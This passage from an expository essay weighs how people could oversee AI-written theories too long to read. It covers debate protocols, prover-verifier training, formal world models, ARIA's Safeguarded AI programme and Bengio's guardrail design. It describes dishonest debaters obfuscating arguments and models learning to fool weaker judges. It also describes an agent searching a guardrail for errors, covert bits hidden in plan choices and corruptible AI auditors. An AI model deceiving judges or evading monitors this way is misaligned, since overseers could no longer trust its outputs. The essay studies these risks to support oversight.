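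A slice can be long. Suppose each variable has three causes and no two variables share one. Tracing one variable back five levels gives a slice of 364 variables, and tracing it back ten gives 88,573. Shared causes make the slice smaller, but in a tightly connected theory it may still include almost everything. In a climate model, where the atmosphere, oceans and ice affect one another, a slice for next century's rainfall in one region would contain most of the code.

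One can shorten a slice by keeping only the lines that ran in the case being explained. For example, a program may open a valve if the pressure is above 200. If the pressure was 150, the shorter slice omits whatever happens after the valve opens. That is reasonable for explaining this one result, but the omitted code could contain a fault that causes an accident at a pressure of 201.

The method also requires that the theory produced the answer. In the Scientist AI design, the inference machine answers directly from its weights. A slice of a written theory would show how that theory leads to an answer, but the machine might have reached the same answer another way.

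### Claims about every case

Safety properties are usually claims about every case, such as "the reactor never overheats". A random sample can support the claim that overheating is rare, and a local explanation can show why the reactor stayed cool on one occasion. Neither rules out an accident in a case nobody examined. Fifty yes-or-no sensors have about 10^15 possible combinations of readings, so a billion tests would cover roughly one in a million of them.

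Parts can support a claim about every case if the theory consists of modules with stated interfaces. An interface says what a module assumes about its inputs and what it guarantees about its outputs. Suppose a heating system has three modules with these guarantees:

| Module | Guarantee |
|---|---|
| Sensor | Each reading is within 2 °C of the true temperature |
| Controller | The heater is off after any reading of 90 °C or more, until a reading falls below 90 °C |
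| Heater | The temperature rises by at most 3 °C between readings, and not at all while the heater is off |

If the heater is on, the last reading was below 90 °C, so the true temperature at that moment was below 92 °C. It can rise by at most 3 °C before the next reading. A system that starts below 92 °C therefore always stays below 95 °C. The reader can see this from the three guarantees alone, even if each module contains a million lines of code.

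Someone still has to establish that each module meets its guarantee in every case, but they can check one module at a time. If the guarantee is a formal statement about the module's code, a proof assistant can check a proof of it. People would still have to read the interfaces and the argument that combines them, and test whether the guarantees hold for real sensors and heaters. If a theory had 1,000 modules, each with a one-page interface, reading the interfaces at a page an hour would take one person half a year, so a small team could do it.

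Mathematicians already rely on a lemma's statement without rereading its proof. This practice also helped group theorists divide the classification of finite simple groups among about 100 people. In a climate model, errors in different modules can compensate for one another. Checking the ocean module alone against a stated guarantee would expose that module's errors, but only if somebody could write a guarantee that is both accurate and short.

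A preference for short theories wouldn't produce these interfaces by itself. Stating a guarantee that already follows from a module's code lengthens the theory's description without improving its predictions, so the simplicity prior would penalize it. Designers who want theories that people can check in parts would have to reward the machine separately for writing them that way.

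## Questioning the AI about a theory nobody can read whole

Even if a theory isn't divided into modules, people can examine it piece by piece. Under the Scientist AI plan, they can ask the AI what supports each of its reasons, and then what supports that. Bengio and colleagues compare this to scientists questioning one another's claims in peer review. People learn about the theory this way only if the AI's answers reflect the theory it actually used.

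### The cost of following one path

Suppose a conclusion depends on all 10 million statements of a medical theory, and the AI arranges its explanation as a tree. Ten items at the top summarise the case for the conclusion. Each rests on ten more detailed items, and so on down to the seventh level, which consists of the statements themselves (10^7 is 10 million). Someone who follows one path to the bottom reads ten items at each level, or 70 in all. At a minute per item, that takes 70 minutes, compared with 83 years for the whole theory.

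But the reader has to choose which item to expand at each level. If one of the 10 million statements is false and the reader chooses at random, the chance of reaching the group of ten that contains it is one in a million. To do better, the reader has to notice at every level which item depends on the false statement. A reader who chose correctly 90 percent of the time at each level would choose correctly at all seven levels slightly less than half the time. Even a 90 percent rate is optimistic, because an item near the top, such as "the drug does not harm the liver", rests on a million statements and may look just as plausible if one of them is false.

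The tree is more useful to a reader who already suspects something. A liver specialist worried about a particular enzyme can go straight to the relevant branch.

### Letting a second AI choose the path

Another AI could do the searching. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a zero-sum game in which two AIs take turns making short statements about a question, and a human then judges which one gave the most true and useful information. In a debate over an explanation tree, one AI would defend the conclusion while its opponent named the weakest item, then the weakest item beneath that, until they reached a statement the judge could decide was true or false. The judge might then have to check only one statement out of 10 million.

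*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI that proposes a large change to a program. Its opponent objects that one function returns a wrong value for a certain input. The first AI defends the function step by step, and the opponent disputes one step, which calls a standard library. The first AI cites the library's documentation, and the opponent replies that the documentation describes a different version. A person can settle the dispute by looking up which version is installed, without understanding the rest of the program.

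The 2018 proposal included a proof that a judge with little time could settle enormously complicated questions in this way. But the proof assumed that both debaters had unlimited computing power, so an honest debater could always find its opponent's mistake.

### Flaws that neither side can find

Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), tested debate with people as both debaters and judges, mostly on physics questions. Dishonest debaters found many tricks, such as making a vague statement and later claiming to have meant whatever was convenient. The researchers changed the rules to stop them. Under the new rules, the opponent can question a copy of an AI debater saved before the debate continued, so the copy doesn't know what was said later, and can quote any contradictions.

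Researchers studying debate found no remedy for obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments that both debaters know are wrong, though neither can find the mistake.

For example, suppose a 600-digit number is the product of two large primes. A fast test shows that the number isn't prime, but no known method can find its factors quickly on an ordinary computer. A dishonest debater claims the number is prime, divides the possible factors up to its square root into ten ranges, and says none of them contains a factor. One of the ten claims must be false, but the honest debater can't tell which without factoring the number. If the honest debater picks a range at random, that range usually contains no factor, and the dishonest debater can divide it into ten again.

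A judge who knew that factoring is hard could dismiss this argument, and Barnes and Christiano don't expect the example to cause trouble in practice. They were more worried about the physics questions they studied, because they could construct obfuscated arguments for all of them, and these looked much like honest ones. Honest arguments were also long, and two had around 30 parts each when less than half had been written out. Judges often needed to be at least 99 percent sure about a single part to favour the honest side.

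Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and fails if any one is wrong. If exactly one is wrong and nobody knows which, an honest debater can say only that each step has a 0.1 percent chance of being the mistake. A dishonest debater can say the same about an argument with no mistakes. A judge who checks one random step will find it correct 99.9 percent of the time in the flawed argument and always in the sound one.

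Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust a long argument only if random checks would probably expose a flaw. The argument must be either short enough to check thoroughly or robust enough to fail only when many steps are wrong. Random sampling has the same limit, so a second AI doesn't remove it.

The problem could be worse for theories written in unfamiliar concepts. Barnes and Christiano note that human experts are often rightly confident of an answer but can't write an argument for it that a layperson could check. Similarly, an AI might detect that a theory's conclusion about a drug is wrong by using concepts that don't match the steps of the human-readable explanation. The AI could then infer that one of the 10 million statements was false but couldn't identify which.

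### Writing the whole argument out

One solution is to require the first AI to write out its argument in full, in steps simple enough for a person to judge. The second AI reads all of it and names a step it considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) prove that an honest AI can then win with only slightly more computation than the reasoning itself takes, even if its opponent has unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the argument.

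Obfuscation fails here because the second AI can go through the steps one by one. In the prime number example, the dishonest debater would have to write out a check of every possible factor, which would take far too long.

This method also covers arguments that depend on human judgement, for which the PCP theorem doesn't hold. Suppose an AI reviews studies of whether caffeine helps students learn. It leaves out one study and estimates that 75 percent of people would say it has a clear methodological flaw. If the second AI objects, human raters examine the study, and the first AI wins if close to 75 percent of them see the flaw.

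The number of judgements needed can be very large even if it doesn't grow. The protocol has to measure the raters' opinion precisely, because small errors in many estimates could add up. The published version needs about 20 million ratings of the disputed step, enough to estimate the percentage to within about a sixth of a point, even for an argument whose conclusion shifts no more than the individual judgements do. A better-tuned version might need far fewer, but the number still rises with the square of the argument's sensitivity to small changes in judgement.

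The theorem assumes that there is a complete argument humans can check, and that the AI can write it out. For a conclusion drawn from a vast theory, such an argument might be much longer than the theory. The AIs must also predict human judgements accurately, and those judgements must be right. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies protocols of this kind that use one AI and no opponent.

### Estimating which parts are wrong

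In prover-estimator debate, the method in the 2025 paper, one AI (the prover) divides its conclusion into parts, and a second AI (the estimator) says how likely each part is to be true. The prover then picks a part and claims that the estimate for it is too high or too low. They repeat this process with that part until they reach a question that a human can judge. The score for each round depends on how the estimator's earlier probability compares with its newer ones or, at the end, with the human's judgement. The prover gains in proportion to the error if it named the right direction, and loses if it named the wrong one. The method doesn't require the full argument, and the estimator doesn't have to find the flaw.

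In the prime number example, the estimator could give each of the ten claims a 90 percent chance of being true. The prover doesn't know which claim is false either, so it will probably pick a true one, and the estimate for that claim is off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover divides that range into ten again, the error falls to about one point. The prover therefore gains very little from an argument whose flaw it can't locate.

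Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any dishonest prover, there is an estimator with comparable computing power that keeps the prover's average winnings low, even if the argument is obfuscated. They also prove that an honest prover can win against any estimator, but only if it can correctly answer every question in its tree and its argument is stable.

An argument is stable if small errors in its parts can't have a large effect on its conclusion. Suppose 400 of 600 studies find that a drug works. At least 100 of those 400 would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared. If each has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, the chance of losing the majority is at most 4 percent, or four times the error rate of a single study, however the errors are related. In a proof with 1,000 steps, the chance of an error can be 1,000 times the error rate of a single step. If each step has a 0.1 percent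 chance of being wrong, the proof could be certain to contain an error.

The method rejects even a true conclusion if the prover has only unstable arguments for it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that AIs could prove the mathematical parts of an argument in Lean and debate the other parts, such as claims that depend on many separate pieces of evidence.

Stability could also make training much faster. An opponent picking paths at random in the ten-way, seven-level tree would find a single false statement about once in 10 million debates. But if errors at most double at each level, the number of debates needed for a useful training signal is proportional to 2^7, or 128.

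These results are far from a working method. The bound on the estimator's computation includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of parts at each level. For ten parts, this factor is about a billion. The proof also constructs the estimator from the true answers, which nobody has in practice, so it shows that a good estimator exists but not that training would find one. A dishonest prover's low winnings, and the incentive to be honest that they create, are averages over many questions, so a wrong answer could still win a particular debate. An earlier version of the main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability. Three of the paper's authors found and corrected the error, and the current version dates from July 2026.

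### Training AIs to write checkable answers

All of these methods require a person to read some of what an AI writes. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied how training affects the readability of a model's solutions, using models from the GPT-4 family and school mathematics problems. They first rewarded a model only for correct final answers. It solved more problems, but its solutions became longer, often worked through the same problem in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible. People given 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct made nearly twice as many errors with these solutions as with those of a less heavily trained model, according to OpenAI's summary of the research, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024).

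The researchers then trained the model against a verifier, a smaller model whose initial training had used about a thousandth as much computing power. The verifier learned to distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones. The larger model had to produce solutions that the verifier would accept, sometimes correct and sometimes incorrect. Incorrect solutions that the verifier accepted became training examples for the next round, so it learned to reject solutions with the same flaws.

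By the end of training, people could judge the model's honest solutions as accurately as those it wrote before training. The model gained about half as much accuracy as it did when rewarded for correctness alone, a loss Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax". The verifier's size mattered. Training became unstable with a verifier a tenth as large, and one as large as the prover didn't become harder to fool. The solutions were hard to read in both cases. The model also learned to write incorrect solutions that people were less likely to catch, although that result comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

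A small verifier can therefore partly replace human readers. But the training used problems with known answers, which a new theory of a disease wouldn't have.

In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) tried to avoid the tax by dividing the work between two models. One learns to solve problems, and the other learns to rewrite the solutions in a form that a small verifier can check, without changing the final answer. The solver got 57.0 percent of test problems right, and the rewritten solutions got 56.9 percent. A single model trained in roughly the earlier way got 22.3 percent. Kim and Lee say this model may have done badly partly because it had no chance to reason before writing its solution. They used small models from 2023 and 2024. The rewritten solutions were generally shorter and better organised, but Kim and Lee didn't test whether people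 found them easier to check.

### Debates in front of human and AI judges

In some earlier studies, debate helped judges when the debaters could quote from a text that the judges couldn't see. Without that advantage, debate didn't consistently do better than letting the judges answer alone.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) collected 507 judgements from people on unfamiliar scientific and technological subjects, such as mirror life. Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. The share of correct choices rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. When a single AI argued for one of the statements, accuracy didn't improve (51.3 percent before and 48.8 percent after). Someone who questions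 one AI about its own theory is in a similar position to the people who heard from a single AI, so it may be worth adding a second AI to argue against the theory.

Still, 57.6 percent is not much better than guessing. After a debate on one question, people also did better on a related question (58.4 percent, up from 50.6), but the difference wasn't statistically significant, so it's unclear whether they learned anything they could use elsewhere. A weighted vote among several judges raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 percent.

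People couldn't judge millions of debates, so AIs would have to judge many of them. In one of Carro and colleagues' tests, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.8 to 90.4 percent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, though that drop could be due to chance. In most of their settings, AI judges didn't improve nearly as much as people did.

Debate may be more useful for training AIs than for settling individual questions. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve difficult mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. Without debate, the model learned to write solutions that the judge accepted even when they were wrong, so its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. The researchers then had the same model also play a critic, rewarded for convincing the judge that a solution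 was wrong. The judge remained reliable for much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak of 74.7 percent. Accuracy peaked at 72.6 percent without debate and reached 77.3 percent with training on the true answers.

In early trials, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long texts. Kenton and colleagues solved this by limiting objections to 150 words. They think critics trained without such restrictions will probably learn to exploit the judge. They also cite a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in which solutions became more accurate but the critic still learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections. A word limit makes it harder to mislead the judge, but it also restricts honest critics. A critic can identify a false statement in an explanation tree in 150 words, but that may not be enough to explain why a whole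 branch is doubtful.

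## What human oversight would rest on in each case

If an AI's theories stay short, people can oversee the AI mainly by reading them. If the theories become vast, people have to rely on what they can still control, such as which question they ask and whether they act on the answer.

### If theories stay short

The readers would have to be specialists, because even a one-page theory of liver disease means little to somebody who doesn't know how the liver works. Ideally they would also be independent of the company that built the AI. They could catch mistakes that tests on past data miss, such as a hospital program predicting costs when doctors care about need. They might also spot a hidden goal. Bengio and colleagues argue that instructions for pursuing one would make a theory longer without improving its predictions, and a reader of a short theory has a fair chance of noticing such instructions.

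Even so, there may be too much to read. *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann 2026), the plan for a British research programme, cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line toolkit for biologists, a job estimated to take human engineers 2 to 17 weeks. Reading the result would take eight working weeks at 50 lines to the page and a page an hour.

Theories could accumulate in the same way. If an AI wrote 1,000 ten-page theories a day, reading them all would take about 1,800 full-time specialists. Reading only the 1 percent that somebody planned to use would take about 18. But theories that look fine separately can be wrong in combination, and a year's worth of that 1 percent would form more than six million pairs.

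Jeannot thinks human reviewers couldn't cope with even ten times today's volume of scientific papers. He also expects that fewer people will later be able to judge what an AI writes, because universities have less reason to train doctoral students if an AI can do in hours what takes a student three years.

### If theories become vast

Suppose a theory with 10 million statements predicts how a national electricity grid behaves, and an AI uses it to plan which power stations to run. Nobody can read the theory, but people still control a good deal:

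| What people control | Example | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The question | Ask whether a plan could cut off a hospital, as well as what it costs | Nobody thinks to ask about some danger |
| The safety specification | The grid's frequency must stay between 49.5 and 50.5 hertz | The rule omits something important |
| The checker | A small program checks a proof that the plan obeys the rule | The proof relies on a false theory |
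| The tests | Engineers compare predictions with last winter's records | Next winter is different |
| The decision | Operators can reject the plan and use a simpler one | They can't tell which plans to reject |

Ammann expects that as AI writes more proofs, people will base their trust on the specifications and assumptions, and will need to audit both carefully. In this example, the specification fits on one line, but the assumptions include the whole theory.

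Engineers can design the system so that the theory has to be right about only the next few moments. In an earlier essay, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Ammann describes pairing a capable but untrusted controller with a simple backup. Before each step, the system checks whether the backup could still bring the grid to safety afterwards. If it couldn't, or if measurements differ from the theory's predictions, the backup takes over. This works only for dangers that appear quickly and that a backup can reverse, so it wouldn't work for a drug whose side effects appear after ten years.

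People can also limit an untrusted AI's freedom to choose. If 1,024 plans satisfied the specification, the AI's choice among them could carry ten bits of hidden information. Ammann suggests requiring a proof that an answer is the only acceptable one, so that the AI can only give that answer or decline.

### The world model in guaranteed safe AI

In guaranteed safe AI, a proof of safety is only as good as the world model behind it. Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options by how much safety each would provide if it worked:

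| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None; the training data contain unstated assumptions about the world |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of causal models, which people test by checking that it gives enough probability to particular human theories |
| 3 | One or more causal models that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound simplifications of the laws of physics |
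| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world |

Level 3 is possible only if experts can review the whole model. A vast model could probably reach only level 2. Dalrymple and colleagues also place the Scientist AI's approach at level 2, unless its models pass further checks. The level 2 test is fairly weak, since a machine could give Newton's laws a high probability and still be wrong about a new drug.

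Level 4 replaces reading with proof, but it would take immense computing power. Physics alone also can't settle whether a molecule is toxic, because that depends on facts about human cells. Level 5 suits narrow claims about software, such as the claim that a program never outputs a password. One system can mix levels, using strict models of its own sensors and looser models of the people around it.

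Critics doubt that anyone can build good enough models of the most serious dangers. Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, considers a proof that a DNA synthesis machine can't make anything harmful. He argues that precisely predicting a new virus's effects would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, and a body has about 36 trillion cells. Even with a valid proof, the owner would have to establish that the physical machine was the one the proof described.

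Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used program for testing software, objects in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that somebody still has to show that a world model matches reality. He would rather people spent that effort studying the dangers directly.

Ammann replies that a safety model can be vague as long as it is never wrong. For example, predicting where each pedestrian will walk might take a very long theory, but the rule that no pedestrian moves faster than 10 metres per second fits on one line. A car that relied on this rule would be safer but slower, because it would have to allow for people sprinting into the road. A safety model can therefore be much shorter than an accurate theory of the same subject, which may be the best hope for keeping world models readable.

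Ammann proposes checking whether any protein encoded by a DNA sequence could help a virus enter a human cell. Blocking every such sequence would also block some useful gene therapies. It is harder to ensure that the model covers every route to harm. Dickson points out that somebody could use gene-editing tools to insert a harmful sequence directly into a cell, which a test for viral entry would miss. A comment on Dickson's article describes the same difficulty in software, where a series of innocent-looking requests might trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's server.

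Steve Omohundro, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, would avoid modelling the biology. A safety board would approve a list of DNA sequences, and the proof would show only that the machine can't make anything else. That is much easier to prove, but the board's members would have to judge each sequence.

Dalrymple and colleagues also answer the objection that the world is too complex to model. They argue that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, then sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This is a good reason to think an AI could have such a model, but not that people could audit it.

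### Where ARIA's programme stands

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) began funding this approach in mid-2024. Its programme, also called Safeguarded AI, has a £59 million budget and is due to end in late 2027. ARIA originally aimed to show that AI could manage systems such as supply chains under mathematical guarantees, and so to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its proposals.

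Dalrymple, then the programme's director, later cancelled a plan to fund a specialist machine-learning team. He explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models were improving so fast that he expected them to acquire most of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this work into tools for writing and checking formal models.

Ammann has since become director, with Dalrymple as an adviser. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the agency has dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems, though the first-round projects will finish. It now concentrates on cybersecurity, and a call for teams to build, verify or attack security-critical software closed on 1 July 2026. In a plan from May, Ammann says that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

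Cybersecurity is urgent, but proofs are also easier to use there. A program's code defines exactly what the program does, so a proof can show whether the code meets a specification of what it should do. Nobody has such an exact description of a disease or an economy. Ammann lists climate and epidemic models among possible later uses and says the goal there may have to shift from correctness to consistency, but a consistent model can still be false. ARIA's programme may well show how much AI-written code people can safely rely on, but it is unlikely to settle whether experts can audit a large model of the natural world.

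### Blocking an action when the risk is too high

Bengio's Scientist AI design uses rules in ordinary language and estimates the probability that an action would break them. It doesn't need a mathematical definition of harm, which Bengio told 80,000 Hours is "essentially impossible" to write where people and society are involved.

When another AI proposes an action, the Scientist AI works out the plausible readings of a safety rule and estimates the probability that the action would violate at least one of them. The system blocks the action if that probability is above a set limit. Suppose the limit is 1 percent and the rule has two plausible readings. The action has a 0.1 percent chance of violating the first, which is 90 percent likely to be the intended one, and a 5 percent chance of violating the second. The average risk, weighted by how likely each reading is, is about 0.6 percent, which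 would pass. But the probability of violating at least one reading is at least 5 percent, so the system blocks the action.

The network's risk estimate may be inaccurate, so Bengio and colleagues would add a confidence interval and make the limit stricter when the interval is wide. An action with an estimated risk of 0.4 percent might fail the check if the interval ran from 0.1 to 2 percent. In doubtful cases, the system could refer the decision to a person.

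People can check several things about the number without reading any theories:

- **The limit.** If an AI takes 1,000 actions, each with an independent 0.1 percent risk, the chance of at least one harmful result is 63 percent. An AI that acts often needs a much lower limit than 1 percent.
- **The track record.** Of 10,000 approved actions with an estimated risk of 0.5 percent, about 50 should turn out to be harmful.
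- **Consistency.** A factory fire that injures someone can't be more probable than a factory fire.
- **Known dangers.** Auditors can submit actions that they know to be harmful and count how many get through.
- **The block itself.** The code that compares the estimate with the limit is short enough to read.

The track record provides the least evidence about the worst dangers. To be 95 percent confident that a risk is below one in a million, people would need about three million cases without harm, and nobody can run such a trial for a catastrophe. People also never see what a blocked action would have done. The confidence interval covers small errors in the theories the machine has found, but it may not reflect a good theory the machine has missed.

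A capable agent could also search for the guardrail's mistakes. If the guardrail wrongly approved one dangerous action in 10,000, an agent that tried 30,000 independent variations would have a 95 percent chance of getting one through. Bengio called a completely adversarial contest "hopeless" for this reason. He proposes training the agent and the guardrail together, so that the agent doesn't learn to exploit cases where the guardrail is unsure, but that wouldn't help with an agent somebody else had trained.

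### What to do about theories people can't review

One response is to use only theories that people can read, at least for dangerous decisions. Readers can then foresee failures that no test has produced and object to an assumption before anybody acts on it. The drawback is lower accuracy. If a readable theory found 90 percent of tumours and an unreadable one found 93 percent, using the readable one would mean missing 3,000 more tumours in every 100,000 patients who had one. Hatfield-Dodds expects that explicitly written software won't match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. Companies would face pressure to use the better predictor, so a restriction would probably need the force of law. It would be easiest to defend where a short, cautious safety model is enough, as with the car.

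Another response is to have AI systems audit the theories. Only this response can keep up with the number of theories, and Ammann hopes that better tools will let a small team supervise a much larger group of AI agents. People can often confirm an error once an auditor has pointed it out, but when the auditor reports no errors, they have to trust it. Jeannot warns that AI systems built on the same models and data will share blind spots. If three auditors each missed 10 percent of errors independently, only 0.1 percent would get past all three. If they shared a blind spot that hid 5 percent of errors, they would miss at least 5 percent, no matter how many auditors with the same blind spot were added.

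An auditor might also be dishonest, and Bengio compares such a monitor to a prison guard whom the prisoners can corrupt. He agreed that building a separate monitor as capable as the system it watches would roughly double the computing needed. Formal proofs avoid much of this problem, but they can't show that a world model is true. Ammann therefore wants AI to help experts write world models without taking over the job, and wants people to be able to audit the result.

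Governments and companies could also pay people to digest the theories, as mathematicians have begun to do with AI-written proofs. This is the only response that adds to what people understand, and it would keep training the experts whom Jeannot fears losing. It is also slow. If an expert costs £100,000 a year, ARIA's £59 million would buy 590 years of work, enough to read about 1.2 million pages once. The money would go further if experts started with the models behind the most dangerous decisions, and if AI systems drafted explanations for them to test. Some subjects may have no short explanation.
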